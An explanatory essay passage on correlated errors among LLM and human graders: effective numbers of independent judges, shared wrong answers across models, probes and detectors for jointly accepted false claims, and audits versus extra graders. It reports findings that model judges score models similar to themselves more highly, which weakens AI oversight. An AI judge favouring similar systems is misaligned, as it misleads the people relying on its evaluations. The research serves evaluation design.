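If evaluators' biases have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements can never reduce bias more than 1/ρ independent evaluators would, however many are on the panel. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 evaluators trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements reduces bias about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

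In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93, because the best judges tended to make errors on the same items. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

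The nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. For independent judges of the same accuracy, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The models' errors overlapped even more than their unanimous labels show. All nine were wrong on the 51 items mentioned earlier, but they chose the same wrong label on only about 29 of them. If the only labels had been pass and fail, they would have agreed on all 51.

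Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models' labels. But the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't show the errors that people most often share.

Changing the model family helped more in the product-listing study by Scarinci and colleagues. Their 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families.

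More capable models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

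*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models with a measure called CAPA, which uses the probabilities two models assign to each answer to calculate how much more they agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. Harder questions made the models only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. Goel and colleagues also found model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. A panel of similar judges could therefore favor the same AI system.

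Apparent errors that judges share are not always real. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of one judge's most confident errors and found that three other models each repeated at least 80 of them. But 72 of the 84 came from datasets with several human raters per item, and the raters were unanimous on only ten of those 72. On many of the rest, the models may have agreed with a minority of the raters.

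### Mixing people and models

People and models often fail on different items. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. This fits with GPT-5 finding errors in medical answers that all the human annotators had passed.

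Two graders who are frequently wrong can often be wrong on the same items, even if their errors are independent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of trained models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The experts' vote was wrong on 52 pitches and the models were wrong on 33. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. The models therefore added nearly as much variety as a grader with independent errors would, but more than a fifth of the pitches were still misjudged by both.

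### Less correlation, but similar joint acceptance

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families make better pairs. They had 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims from five datasets were true. Besides the models' yes-or-no answers, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize true claims from a model's internal activity. A "mass-mean" probe compares that activity with the averages for true and false claims, while a "logistic" probe uses logistic regression to learn how to weight it.

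| Probe | Pair of models | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families consistently lowered the correlation, but joint acceptance fell by less than one percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. As the formula for c implies, joint acceptance also depends on each grader's error rate. Two families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate, appeared only in mixed pairs. When the researchers left them out, joint acceptance with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

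Accuracy affected joint acceptance more than the models' origins did. With the mass-mean probe, joint acceptance was 9.1% over all pairs, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers after the researchers matched how often each said "true". The probes made fewer errors, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an evaluator would do better to measure a pair's shared errors than to rely on the models' origins.

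### What contradictions reveal

That measurement normally requires known answers. Gorbett and colleagues get a minimum without them by counting how often two graders both accept both claims in the contradictory pairs described earlier. Suppose that two graders judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, they also both accept the true claim. The method then gives a minimum of 6% for the rate at which both accept the false claim, although the real rate is 10%. It misses the other four pairs because at least one grader rejected the true claim.

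The minimum is most informative for graders who contradict themselves, and it is zero for those who never do, however often they are wrong. The models' own answers leaned toward "yes", and the method certified between 71% and 98% of their joint acceptances, depending on the dataset. Correcting for this lean lowered the range to 30–78%. The range for the probes was 5–77%. A badly written pair in which both claims are true can make the minimum too high.

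Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both models had accepted. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on. On datasets it had not seen, it scored 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic ones, and for some pairs it did worse than guessing.

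The detector worked just as well with the internal activity of only one of the two models, and a logistic probe trained to recognize true claims did better, at 0.90. So there was no special sign of a shared error to find, and the best detector was a more accurate grader. Ranking claims by the logistic probes' uncertainty, which required no further labels, reached 0.77. An evaluator could try the same with human graders by asking how confident they are and auditing more of the hesitant agreements, but a mistake that graders shared confidently would still look safe.

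### A third grader or an audit?

In the invented example, the adjudicator already reviews the answers the two experts disagree on, so a third grader could read just the 600 that both accepted, 36 of which are flawed. If the flaws follow the "easy and hard" pattern, the third grader would catch about 16 of the 36. If some flaws get past every grader, the number would be closer to seven. In both cases, the evaluator would learn how many errors the third grader found but not how many remain.

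Suppose a thorough audit check takes as long as four ordinary readings. The hours a third grader would spend would then be enough for 150 random checks. The earlier audit made that many, found nine of the flawed answers, and estimated the total at 36, give or take 20. A third grader may remove more or fewer errors than the audit, but only the audit estimates how many there were.

It therefore makes sense to audit first and choose a remedy based on the errors found. If the errors are scattered oversights, a third grader is likely to catch many of the rest. If they need knowledge the graders lacked, a grader from another field would help more, provided the adjudicator can follow that grader's objections. If they come from a belief the whole field shares, the evaluator needs a different kind of check, such as running the code.
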